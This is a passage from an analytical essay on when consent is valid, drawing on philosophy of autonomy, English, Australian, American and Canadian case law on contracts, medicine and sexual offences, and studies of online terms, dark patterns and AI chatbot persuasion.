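Pettigrew's verdicts apply even when the consent-receiver had no part in forming the preference. This is harder to accept for anyone who thinks, like Bromwich and Millum, that lies invalidate consent because they give the consent-receiver control over the decision. The visitor has never met the owner's family and has no control over the owner's decision. If the family had trained the owner to give things up and then asked for her savings, both Pettigrew's explanation and Bromwich and Millum's would count against the family.

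### Same desires, different histories

In a hypothetical case, two women, Tess and Lena, each want to join a religious order and give it their houses. Tess reached this decision over ten years of reading, doubt and visits to other orders. Lena was a committed atheist who campaigned against the order until last night, when its doctors drugged her and rewired her brain. This morning she has the same beliefs and desires as Tess, and is just as glad to have them. The order asks both to sign.

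On structural accounts, a person's autonomy depends only on how her attitudes fit together now. On Harry Frankfurt's version, a desire is fully hers if she wants to have it and to act on it. In a passage on moral responsibility, quoted in Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025), Frankfurt says that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits the rest of his psychology, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Applied to consent, this means Lena's gift is valid if Tess's is.

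Historical accounts deny this. Talbert, in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, describes the historicist claim that two psychological twins may behave in apparently identical ways and yet only one be responsible, purely because their pasts differ. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, explains that looking for inner harmony doesn't help, because a manipulator can produce a coherent set of desires, or even a whole coherent life. Lena's deeper values support her gift, but the order installed those values too. Pettigrew makes the same point about oppression, which can lead someone to adapt first what he wants and then what he wants to want.

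The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reprogramming on this scale global manipulation, to distinguish it from everyday tactics such as guilt-tripping. Mele uses it to argue that a person's history matters to responsibility. In his example, a woman who became exceptionally kind through hard work receives a ruthless killer's values overnight without her consent. He argues that she is not responsible for what she does the next morning. Lena meets every part of his condition. Her old values ruled out even wanting to do the thing, she was responsible for having those values, and recent manipulation reversed them without her consent.

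A defender of Frankfurt can reply that the new Lena is the only Lena there is, and that if nobody can undo the procedure, it would be harsh to say she can never consent to anything again. But a historical account doesn't have to imply this. If she agrees to have a tooth filled because it hurts, the implanted values play no part in her decision. Enoch also allows that a person can make a suspect preference her own, perhaps by learning how she got it and then endorsing it, although the endorsement must itself be autonomous. *Beyond History* highlights Mele's related demand that full autonomy include autonomy in keeping an attitude as well as in acquiring it. Lena might manage this after some years away from the order, but she can't have done so by this morning, and the order should not rely on her signature.

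### The objection from upbringing

Mara grew up in a village that the order runs and has wanted to give it her house for as long as she can remember. She never agreed to her upbringing, but nobody agrees to theirs. If Lena's consent fails because her values came from other people, it seems no one's consent is valid.

Frankfurt's account avoids the objection because it ignores history, but as a result it has to accept Lena's gift. Historical accounts have to specify which histories are harmful.

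Christman grants that no one is self-made. As Enoch describes Christman's view, a preference is autonomous if the person would, on reflection, have endorsed the way she came to have it. Most people would pass this test. Mara might pass too, however badly the order treated her, if it taught her to be thankful for her education. Christman raises this problem for a similar theory of Robert Young's, noting that strong enough conditioning could persist even after a person discovers where her desires came from. He adds further conditions, including that her motives be open to reflection and that her beliefs contain no manifest inconsistency. Enoch thinks that people under deep enough oppression would still count as autonomous under these conditions.

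Mele's condition distinguishes Lena from Mara, because a small child has no settled values for anyone to overwrite. But it describes only one way of losing responsibility, so it doesn't show that Mara's upbringing was harmless. The condition rules out certain pasts without requiring any particular one. Mele gives it this form partly because agents who come into existence fully formed, if they are possible, might be responsible for the first thing they do.

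Another test is whether the influence was hidden. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) argues that adaptation undermines autonomy because the person is necessarily unaware of what explains it. Ordinary upbringing mostly passes this test, since adults can usually work out where their values came from. But Mara can do the same if the order was open about what it was doing.

Pettigrew's account raises more useful questions about Mara, such as whether her village punished doubt and whether she could learn how other people live. Ordinary parents also punish their children and choose what they read. One of Pettigrew's earlier examples shows how hard it is to tell which influences undermine autonomy. An unjust society indulges its boys but criticises and sanctions its girls for selfishness and cruelty, and the girls grow up with sounder values. He is reluctant to say that their choices lack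 autonomy, even though punishment helped to form them. His newer account can treat those choices as autonomous only if the sanctions left the girls enough room to think for themselves. On that reading, a strict home and Mara's village differ in degree, and so do their effects on consent. The upbringing objection therefore shows that outside influence doesn't always spoil consent, though the history of a preference may still matter.

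### Approval after the fact

A year later, Lena may be happy in the order and grateful for what its doctors did. Holt may be grateful for the first child, despite agreeing only to avoid penalties. Some philosophers think that later approval can justify an earlier act. In 1972 Gerald Dworkin wrote of "future-oriented consent". He described parents' restrictions on a child as a wager that the child will later see the restrictions were wise. Rosemary Carter developed the idea in 1977.

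Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, tries to rescue it from its critics, and begins by separating consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws a man's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The owner can be glad afterwards and still demand payment for the bag. What matters for consent, Chwang says, is not minding, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

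1. Consent before an act gets its moral force from the fact that the person does not mind the act.
2. She can have the same attitude afterwards.
3. The attitude has the same force whenever she has it.
4. So consent after an act can make it permissible.

A small example makes this plausible. A graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission only afterward. Chwang had no wish for him to cite it, but didn't mind.

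The main difficulty with approval after the fact is timing. Donald VanDeVeer objected that a person keeps a right until she gives it up, so it is mysterious how consent on Friday could remove a right that somebody infringed on Monday. He added that lightning might kill her on Wednesday, before she could consent, so the morality of Monday's act would depend on chance. Chwang answers that a bank can lend money today because of a future repayment. He also says that if acts are judged by reasonable expectations, an expected approval is as good as an apparent one. A surgeon tricked into believing that her patient agreed is in the same position as someone who reasonably expects later approval.

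But that surgeon, like Bolinger's doctor with the mistaken form, has only an excuse, and expecting later approval could provide nothing more. The third step of the argument also looks doubtful. A person who gives up a claim to compensation must have had one, so the act had already wronged her. Her consent beforehand would have prevented the wrong, but afterwards she can only forgive it, and she has lost the chance to decide whether the act takes place, which is much of what consent is for.

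The problem is harder when the person refused at the time. Chwang considers a Don Juan who has sex with people who refuse him, confident that they will not mind later. He suggests that if a woman truly did not mind afterwards, the man was arguably permitted after all. For those who reject this, he proposes that in sexual matters a refusal at the time outweighs consent at another time. This alternative is far more believable, but it is hard to confine to sex. If Mary Schloendorff had decided afterwards that she didn't mind losing her tumour, the surgeon would still have operated against her instructions. Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, and is also sceptical that subsequent consent can keep the original consent valid once they have tried to revoke it.

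The other difficulty is that the act may itself cause the person to approve of it later. Suppose a surgeon gets two patients to agree to brain surgery for epilepsy by hiding a risk that would have made them refuse. The first patient's seizures stop. She learns about the lie, thinks it over and is glad she had the operation. While operating on the second patient, the surgeon also alters her brain so that she will feel grateful whatever happens.

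Chwang would discount the second patient's approval because brainwashing skips a person's rational processes, though he admits he has not worked out which causal routes are acceptable. If the operation had failed, the first patient would have been angry, but the second would have been just as grateful, so her gratitude is no evidence that the surgeon helped her. The same doubt would arise about the approval of an uploaded person whose values had changed during the upload, or of a fictional character whose makers had altered her to approve. Neither patient had validly consented when the surgeon began to cut, although the first may now choose to forgive him.

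Many real cases fall between these two. A treatment for severe depression changes how a patient feels about nearly everything, including the treatment. Her approval is still some evidence if she can say both what has improved and what she dislikes, and if the improvements matter by the standards she held before. Holt's approval is weaker evidence on that last condition, because Holt now judges parenthood by values that parenthood created. It is still better evidence than Lena's, because the child might have left Holt unmoved.

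Memory can also mislead people. Chwang quotes Peter Gardner on adults who see their schooldays through "rose-tinted spectacles" or dismiss what they suffered then as unimportant. People can also be content with an outcome without preferring it. Enoch cites Peter Railton's report that people with permanent colostomies are happier than they had expected to be, and happier than people with temporary ones, yet would still rather live without them. A doctor who asked them only whether they were content would miss that preference. She should also ask whether they would choose the same again if they could have had the alternative, and share their answers, including any regrets, with the next patient who has to decide.

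## How the law treats flawed agreement

In 1871 Mary Allcard joined an English religious sisterhood, and over the next few years she gave its superior almost everything she owned. The order forbade its sisters to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. Allcard left in 1879 and sued six years later for what remained of the money. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal held that the superior's influence had made the gifts voidable, so Allcard could have cancelled them when she left. Most of the judges still ruled against her because she had waited too long to sue.

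A voidable agreement stands until the wronged party cancels it, while a void agreement never has any legal effect. The difference matters most to people outside the agreement. Suppose a swindler tricks an owner into selling him a painting, then sells it to an honest dealer. If the first sale was voidable and the owner had not yet cancelled it, the dealer generally keeps the painting. If the first sale was void, the swindler never owned the painting, and the original owner can take it back.

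Because the victim can cancel the agreement, her later approval also has a modest legal effect. If she learns the truth, escapes the influence and then confirms the agreement, she loses her right to undo it. Her confirmation doesn't make the original conduct proper, which Chwang hoped later consent could do.

When consent is flawed, contract law mainly lets the person cancel the agreement, medical law lets the patient claim compensation, and the criminal law of sex punishes the offender. Judges therefore usually apply the test for the particular remedy or punishment rather than decide whether the consent was valid in general, and the same consent can pass one test and fail another.

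### Misleading words and lawful silence

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that helps persuade someone to make a contract. In English law, it makes the contract voidable even if the speaker believed the statement. A seller who repeats in good faith that a roof is five years old, when it is twenty, may have to take the house back. If he lied, or had no reasonable grounds for what he said, he may also owe damages. The rule on honest mistakes goes further than Bromwich and Millum's account of lies, because an honestly mistaken seller isn't controlling anyone's decision.

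A true statement can be a misrepresentation if it misleads. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), a seller described farms as let to tenants but did not mention that they had given notice. The court treated the description as misleading, although it was literally true.

Saying nothing is usually lawful. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a New Orleans merchant learned before most of the city that the War of 1812 had ended. He bought a large quantity of tobacco that morning, and its price soon rose by at least 30 per cent. Chief Justice John Marshall of the United States Supreme Court said the buyer had no duty to share his news, but neither side could say or do anything to deceive the other. The Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the buyer had deceived the seller.

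The usual defence of this rule is that people would have less reason to seek out information if they had to share it before they could profit from it. Each side also expects the other to look after its own interests, which is why, as Dougherty notes, sellers may engage in some "puffery" about what they sell. The usual defence is much weaker when a homeowner stays quiet about termites he discovered just by living there. Many American states now require home sellers to disclose serious defects they know about.

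The Federal Court of Australia speech *Unconscionability* says that a party who knowingly lets the other side misunderstand the terms of a written contract may be unable to enforce it. A lender must tell a guarantor about unusual and potentially disadvantageous features of the loan. In the United Kingdom, rules in force since April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 forbid traders to mislead consumers by leaving out important information. People who have come to rely on each other owe each other more candour than strangers do.

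### Undue influence and independent advice

Allcard relied on the doctrine of undue influence, which the House of Lords restated in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). The decision covered eight appeals about wives who had offered their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls explained that influence is undue whenever it would be unfair to treat the resulting consent as an expression of the person's free will.

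Actual undue influence involves open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. Judges can also infer undue influence without evidence of pressure, which lawyers call presumed undue influence. The claimant must normally show that she trusted the other person to manage her affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The other person must then provide one. In a Victorian case that Lord Nicholls cites, an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance against his debts. Nobody could prove that he had pressed them, but he never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

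In some relationships, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient, courts presume conclusively that one person had influence over the other, so a patient doesn't have to prove that she trusted her doctor. But she must still show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls observed, every child's Christmas present to a parent would be suspect. The presumption doesn't cover marriage, because there is nothing strange about a wife making a large gift to her husband.

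A husband can be over-optimistic about his business without exerting undue influence, but he must not explain the deal to his wife inaccurately. If she leaves major financial decisions to him, he must not put his own interests ahead of hers. She does not have to show that the deal was bad for her, though people rarely challenge deals that were good for them.

The usual safeguard is independent legal advice. Lord Nicholls set out what a solicitor should do, as a minimum, before a wife guarantees her husband's debts:

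1. Explain the documents and their practical consequences, including that she could lose her home or become bankrupt.
2. Explain how serious the risks are, with the size of her liability and what the couple could use to pay if the business failed.
3. Tell her clearly that she has a choice and that the decision is hers alone.
4. Check that she wants to go ahead, and get her permission before confirming to the bank that he has advised her.

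The solicitor should do this in plain language, face to face, and without the husband present. He need not approve of the deal, because a competent adult may make an unwise decision for her own reasons. He should refuse to act only if someone is obviously and grievously wronging her.

Advice is better at correcting ignorance than at freeing someone from another person's influence. Lord Nicholls accepted that a woman might fully understand a large gift and still be acting under undue influence. Lord Bingham thought the recommended steps would virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife, but only reduce the risk that he had coerced her. Allcard knew that she was giving her money away, so a lawyer would have helped her more by giving her someone to talk to who did not answer to the superior than by telling her so again.

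In these cases, the husband exerts the influence and the bank receives the guarantee. The bank has to take reasonable steps to see that someone has explained the risks to the wife, and it may normally rely on her solicitor's written confirmation. It doesn't have to investigate the marriage. If the solicitor did his job badly, she can sue him, but the bank can still enforce the guarantee unless it knew, or should have realised, that she had not had proper advice. The result depends on how the consent-receiver behaved, much as it does in Kiener's view of third-party threats. A wife can therefore lose her home through an agreement that her husband obtained improperly.

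The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) made it harder for lenders to avoid the *Etridge* steps. Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she met her partner, who persuaded her to exchange her mortgage-free home and savings for a house he was building. The couple later remortgaged that house for £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of this would pay off his car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that he had exerted undue influence over her, but three courts treated the remortgage as joint borrowing, which would not normally put a bank on its guard. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a lender must follow the *Etridge* steps if it can see that more than a trivial part of a non-commercial joint loan will pay off one borrower's own debts. A lender that does not can lose its security if the other borrower was a victim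 of undue influence.

### Taking advantage of weakness

Unconscionability applies when one party unfairly takes advantage of another's weakness. It can apply even if the victim acted of her own will and the parties had no relationship of trust. The leading Australian case concerns Mr and Mrs Amadio, Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English and little formal education. A bank manager visited their home with a mortgage for them to sign, which would secure the debts of a company their son controlled. According to Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*, he had them sign the document without explaining it. The bank later demanded payment and threatened to sell the mortgaged property.

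In 1983, the High Court of Australia set aside the Amadios' mortgage. Justice Mason asked whether they had a special disadvantage in dealing with the bank, and whether the bank had unfairly exploited it. He found against the bank because it had neither told them facts that would have helped them judge for themselves nor made sure they had independent advice. Chief Justice Gibbs also found against the bank, but on the ground that it had misled the Amadios by not disclosing unusual features of its dealings with their son.

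Since then, Australian judges have often described unconscionability as exploitation, victimisation or predation. Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson (2025), in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On*, find this language too narrow and inconsistent with the decision in *Amadio*. They argue that a stronger party who knows enough about someone's special disadvantage should also lose the benefit of a deal if he carelessly fails to protect her, a failure they call "transactional neglect". Their proposal, like Dougherty's view of the researcher who hasn't read the recent papers, stops the consent-receiver from gaining by taking less care.

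A certificate of independent advice does not guarantee that a lender can enforce a loan, because it can show that a meeting took place without showing that the person was able to judge their own interests. In *Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd* (2022), the lender held certificates of independent legal and financial advice. Bright Law's *Case note* reports that all five judges of the High Court of Australia still sided with the guarantor, and the court set aside the loan, mortgage and guarantee.

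Hard bargaining is still allowed. In a 2003 case, two shopkeepers with a seriously ill daughter needed a new lease so that they could sell their business. The landlord would grant it only if they dropped their legal claims against him, and the court held that this was not unconscionable. The High Court of Australia quoted a parliamentary statement that unconscionable conduct is not at issue in the vast majority of commercial transactions. British and Canadian courts seem to make unconscionability even harder to prove. According to Bigwood and colleagues, they require the terms themselves to be unfair, whereas Australian courts treat unfair terms only as evidence that someone took advantage.

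### Signing the wrong document

Misrepresentation, undue influence and unconscionability make an agreement voidable. A mistake about the document itself can make it void, but only in rare cases. Rose Gallie, aged 78, had broken her glasses when her nephew's friend, Lee, asked her to sign a paper. He told her that it gave her house to her nephew, but it transferred the house to Lee, who borrowed money against the house from a building society.

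In 1970, the House of Lords refused to treat the document as void. To succeed, Gallie had to show that it was radically different from what she thought she was signing and that she had taken proper care. She had intended to give up the house so that her nephew could raise money on it, and the judges did not think the document was different enough from that. She could have cancelled the transfer against Lee because of his fraud, but not against the building society, which had lent the money in good faith.

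In *Petelin v Cullen* (1975), the High Court of Australia accepted the same defence from a landowner who could not read English. He had signed what he thought was a receipt for fifty dollars, but the paper extended someone's option to buy his land. Like Millum and Bromwich's patient who thinks the doctor wants to sketch his blood, the landowner had agreed to something other than what was being asked of him.

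### Battery and negligence

Medical law draws a similar line between misunderstanding what a procedure is and not knowing enough about it. In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), a doctor injected Elizabeth Chatterton near the spine to relieve severe pain around a scar. She lost the feeling in her right leg and said he had not warned her that this could happen. The English court held that a patient who understands the broad nature of a procedure has given real consent, so the doctor has not committed battery. If the doctor failed to explain the risks, the patient's claim is for negligence. The court made an exception for a doctor who withholds information in bad faith.

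If Nora agrees to thyroid surgery and her surgeon removes her tonsils instead, he commits battery. If he removes part of her thyroid without warning her about the risk of hoarseness, she must sue for negligence. Battery requires no harm, but to win in negligence Nora has to show that the surgeon failed to take reasonable care, that she was injured and, normally, that a proper warning would have prevented the injury, so she usually gets nothing if her voice is unharmed.

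This arrangement spares well-meaning doctors from being treated like attackers, but leaves some patients without a remedy when they are denied a decision that was theirs to make. Bromwich and Millum would say that a surgeon who hid a fact he knew would make the patient refuse had no valid consent, but English law could reach that result only by treating his silence as fraud.

The House of Lords partly acknowledged the value of the choice itself in *Chester v Afshar* (2004). A surgeon had not warned Carole Chester that a back operation carried a small risk of serious nerve damage, and she suffered that damage. She claimed that, if warned, she would not have had the operation when she did, but she did not claim that she would never have had it. She won by three votes to two, although a later operation would have carried the same risk.

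For a long time, doctors set the standard for what patients should be told. Under the English rule from *Bolam* (1957), a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords rejected a claim by Amy Sidaway, whose surgeon had not warned her of a less than one per cent risk of damage to her spinal cord. English courts continued to judge most warnings by what doctors usually said.

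The American case *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) set a standard for disclosure based on the patient's point of view. Jerry Canterbury was nineteen when he had back surgery without being told of a roughly one per cent risk of paralysis. He fell from his hospital bed the next day and was left partly paralysed. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably consider it significant. The court also asked whether a prudent person would have refused the operation if properly warned, because it did not want to rely on an injured patient's hindsight. American states still differ over whether to use this standard or one based on what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

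A test based on a reasonable person can miss what matters to a particular patient. In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), an Australian woman who was almost blind in one eye repeatedly asked her surgeon about complications before he operated on that eye. He did not mention a risk of about one in 14,000 to her good eye, and she lost nearly all her sight. The High Court of Australia held that he should have warned her, because even a risk that small mattered to someone with only one working eye.

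The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which gave her a nine to ten per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, partly because she thought most women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. Under *Montgomery*, doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and any material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would.

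Doctors still judge which treatments are reasonable enough to discuss with a patient. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor need not discuss a treatment that she does not consider a reasonable alternative, provided a responsible body of doctors would support her. She must explain all the reasonable alternatives, even if she strongly prefers one. The rule avoids overwhelming patients with every possible treatment, but a patient may never hear of an option that he would have chosen.

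### Deception in sexual offences

Anglo-American criminal law traditionally distinguishes fraud in the factum, which is deception about the sexual act itself, from fraud in the inducement, which is deception about something else, such as a partner's income or intentions. Only the first normally makes the sex non-consensual in law. In one Victorian case, a man had sex with a patient who thought he was performing surgery on her. In another, a man pretended to be the woman's husband.

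Dougherty reports two objections to the distinction between fraud about the act itself and fraud about inducements. The first is that it depends on how much the description of the act includes. If the act is "sex with an unmarried man", a married man who says he is single has deceived his partner about the act itself. The second is that the distinction would not matter in other contexts. For example, fraud about inducements typically undoes an exchange of property. Dougherty calls such an exchange void, though lawyers would usually call it voidable.

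That difference in terms may explain part of the difference between contract law and criminal law. A deceived seller can cancel the sale without the judge having to find that it never took place. Nobody can cancel a sexual encounter, so a criminal court has to choose between treating the deceived person as having consented and convicting the deceiver of a serious offence. This makes a narrow test easier to understand, but it doesn't show which deceptions should invalidate consent.

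In English law, a person consents if she "agrees by choice, and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice" (Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 74). Under section 76, there is no consent if the defendant intentionally deceived her about the nature or purpose of the act, or persuaded her by impersonating someone she knows personally. Judges have had to decide which other deceptions negate consent under section 74.

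English courts have ruled unevenly on whether deception invalidates consent to sex. A man may commit rape if he secretly goes without a condom that his partner insisted on, or if he promises to withdraw but never intends to. In *McNally*, the Court of Appeal held that a young woman who posed as a boy had deceived her partner about the nature of their sexual acts. But judges also held that a man's failure to disclose that he had HIV did not affect his partner's consent, and they upheld a decision not to prosecute an undercover policeman who had a relationship with an environmentalist.

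In *R v Lawrance* (2020), the Court of Appeal tried to explain the pattern. A woman told Jason Lawrance she did not want to risk pregnancy, and he assured her he had had a vasectomy. They had unprotected sex twice. The next morning he confessed in a message that he was still fertile. She became pregnant and had an abortion. A jury convicted him of two counts of rape.

The Court of Appeal quashed those two convictions but left in place others involving different women. It accepted that the woman would not have agreed to unprotected sex if she had known the truth, but held that a lie invalidates consent only if it is closely connected to the performance of the sexual act. The woman had agreed to penetration and ejaculation without a condom, and the judges thought Lawrance had deceived her only about the risks and consequences. They also held that it made no difference whether he had lied or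 failed to tell her.

The trial judge had called this distinction between an act and its consequences artificial. Krebs (2020), in *Rape, consent and a lie about fertility*, makes the related criticism that consent can depend on whether contraception keeps ejaculate or only sperm out of the body. *McNally* also fits the test badly, because the deception there did not change what physically happened. The strongest point in the court's favour is that without some such limit, a lie about wealth or politics could lead to a conviction for rape. The judges said that Parliament, after public debate, should decide whether to widen the law.

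In *R. v. Kirkpatrick* (2022), a Supreme Court of Canada case, a woman had told Ross Kirkpatrick that she would have sex with him only if he wore a condom. The second time they had sex, he did not wear one, and she realised this only afterwards. The trial judge dismissed the sexual assault charge, reasoning that she had agreed to intercourse. All nine Supreme Court judges agreed that there should be a new trial, but they split five to four over the reason.

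The majority held that sex with a condom is physically different from sex without one. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, a condom becomes part of the sexual activity when its use is a condition of consent. On the woman's account, she had therefore not consented to what Kirkpatrick did. The prosecution did not have to prove fraud, which in Canadian law requires dishonesty and a significant risk of serious bodily harm. The majority worried that requiring proof of fraud would leave people unprotected when a partner ignored their condition without causing that risk.

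The other four judges thought this approach was barred by *Hutchinson* (2014), in which the court had treated a man's secret piercing of his condoms as fraud. They read that case as excluding condoms from the definition of the sexual activity, while the majority limited it to cases of condom sabotage. As a result, in Canada there is no consent if a man refuses to wear a condom his partner requires, but if he wears one he has pierced, there may be apparent consent that his fraud invalidates. The minority called this distinction illogical, and it is hard to see why it should matter to the person deceived.

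English courts would probably convict on Kirkpatrick's facts too, if a jury believed the woman. The two countries differ more over lies like Lawrance's. In *Hutchinson*, the Canadian court accepted that exposing a woman to an unwanted risk of pregnancy could be serious enough to support a finding of fraud. A Canadian prosecutor could therefore argue that a false claim of a vasectomy invalidated the woman's consent. *Lawrance* rules out that argument in England.

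### One pitch under three bodies of law

The legal results are easier to compare if the persuasion stays the same. Suppose Ruth is a 74-year-old widow recovering from a stroke. She has the capacity to make her own decisions, but she depends on her doctor, Mark, who visits every week and whose advice she almost always takes. When Mark wants her to agree to something, he tells her the truth, but only the parts that favour saying yes. She would refuse if she heard the rest.

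Mark asks Ruth, one of his patients, to lend most of her savings to his new clinic. He tells her that local people need the clinic and that several doctors want to work there, but not that it already has heavy debts. Ruth knows that she is signing a loan, so the loan isn't void. If Mark's remarks gave her a false picture of the clinic's finances, it may be voidable for misrepresentation. She has a stronger case for undue influence. English law assumes that a doctor has influence over his patient, and a loan this large calls for an explanation. If Mark can't show that Ruth decided freely, she can cancel the loan, even if the clinic is now making money. If she had proper independent advice, that would help his case but not decide it.

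Next, Mark offers to operate on Ruth's back. He describes the operation accurately and tells her about patients who now walk without pain, but leaves out a one per cent risk of paralysis. She knows what he is going to do, so he probably doesn't commit battery unless he hid the risk in bad faith. Under *Montgomery*, he has failed in his duty to warn her. If she is paralysed, she can sue for negligence and argue that she would have refused if warned. If the operation succeeds, she will probably have no claim, although he persuaded her in the same way as he did over the loan.

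Finally, Mark asks Ruth to sleep with him. He says truthfully that he is fond of her and enjoys her company, but doesn't mention that he is married. She knows what she is agreeing to and who he is. Under *Lawrance*, his marriage belongs to the broad circumstances of the encounter, so his silence does not affect her consent. An English prosecutor would instead have to argue that Ruth's dependence had taken away her freedom to choose. Canada's Criminal Code expressly rules out consent that the accused induced by abusing a position of trust, power or authority. A Canadian court could therefore convict Mark because of how he used Ruth's dependence on him, even though everything he told her was true.

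## Agreement sought by software and AI systems

Mark had to win Ruth's trust over many visits, whereas a website can ask millions of people for their agreement in a day and record whatever they click. Researchers have measured how people respond to such requests, mostly when little was at stake, and governments have begun to decide which clicks count as consent.

### Terms that nobody reads

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. The participants, communications undergraduates according to MediaPost's *Web users agree to anything online study finds*, believed they were testing a real site. They could open its privacy policy or skip it with a "quick join" button, and 74 per cent skipped it. The policy would have taken about half an hour to read, but those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds there. Everyone then saw the terms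 of service, which assigned each user's first-born child to NameDrop. According to Obar, 93 per cent accepted the terms and 98 per cent failed to notice the clause.

In *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the exercise with 500 adults aged 50 or over. The results were similar, with 83.4 per cent accepting terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ".

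Neither study reports a comparison group that saw short, plain terms, so they can't show whether people skipped the documents because they were long, because of the page's design or because they seemed unimportant. Length alone would be reason enough to skip them. *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar, 2024) measured the policies of 70 real digital services and found that the policies of 57 services would each take an hour or more to read. Those of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS ran to 123,049 words, which would take about ten hours to read.

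A student who clicked "quick join" knew that she was joining a social network. On Millum and Bromwich's account, that may be all she needs to understand to permit the network's ordinary operation. But a company that hides an important term where it knows nobody will look controls her decision, just as the researcher who buries a risk in jargon controls a participant's. Her agreement to the clause about her child has a more basic defect, because she did not know anyone was asking for it.

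Contract law is less protective. American courts generally enforce terms behind an "I agree" button if the page gave reasonable notice of them, even if the customer didn't read them. Courts would not enforce an extreme term, such as the transfer of a child, but they do enforce more ordinary terms that matter to customers, such as a promise to settle disputes by private arbitration.

### Interfaces that steer the choice

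Companies can also get more people to agree by changing the page that asks for their agreement. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their real preferences, or manipulate them into taking certain actions.

Luguri and Strahilevitz offered Americans a data protection and identity theft plan, which the participants believed would cost them money. A control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, in which the page recommended accepting and offered "other options" in place of a plain refusal. A third group saw an aggressive version that also made people sit through further screens before they could say no. Slides by Strahilevitz (2022) give the results:

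| Version of the page | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who dropped out as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

Everyone was offered the same plan, so the differences come from the page's design. Even on the more cautious count, about seven in ten of those who accepted under the aggressive design would probably have refused under the neutral one. The company's records would not show which ones, because a customer who wanted the plan and one who gave up trying to refuse it would both be recorded as having clicked to accept.

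A later experiment suggests that people can give in easily to dark patterns even when they mind giving up their data. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that Strahilevitz and three colleagues asked more than 1,700 people to sign up for a convincing imitation of a video streaming service, with six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private setting every time. Dark patterns still led many of these people to give up data, against an aim they knew they had. But the researchers had assigned them that aim, and people may defend their own more carefully.

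Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had internet users install a browser extension that varied the cookie requests they saw on real websites. In preliminary results, users accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns. Hiding the other options behind one more click raised acceptance the most, while purely visual changes had smaller effects.

An extra click puts far less pressure on a person than the panic Alan felt on live television, and even he might have been able to refuse. If the validity of consent depends on how hard the pressure was to resist, most cookie consent would be valid. It is harder to defend if validity depends on whether the consent-receiver controlled the decision by improper means, because the extra click was meant to change the decision and often did.

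### AI systems that argue

Unlike a web page, which makes the same case to everyone, a chatbot can answer each person's objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI systems and skilled people do this, using four experiments with 6,923 participants.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved participants relative to the control group, and how much further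 the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Every human debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. As an incentive, the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores then rose by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

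The AI systems' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human message length and pace, the systems did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI system or to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

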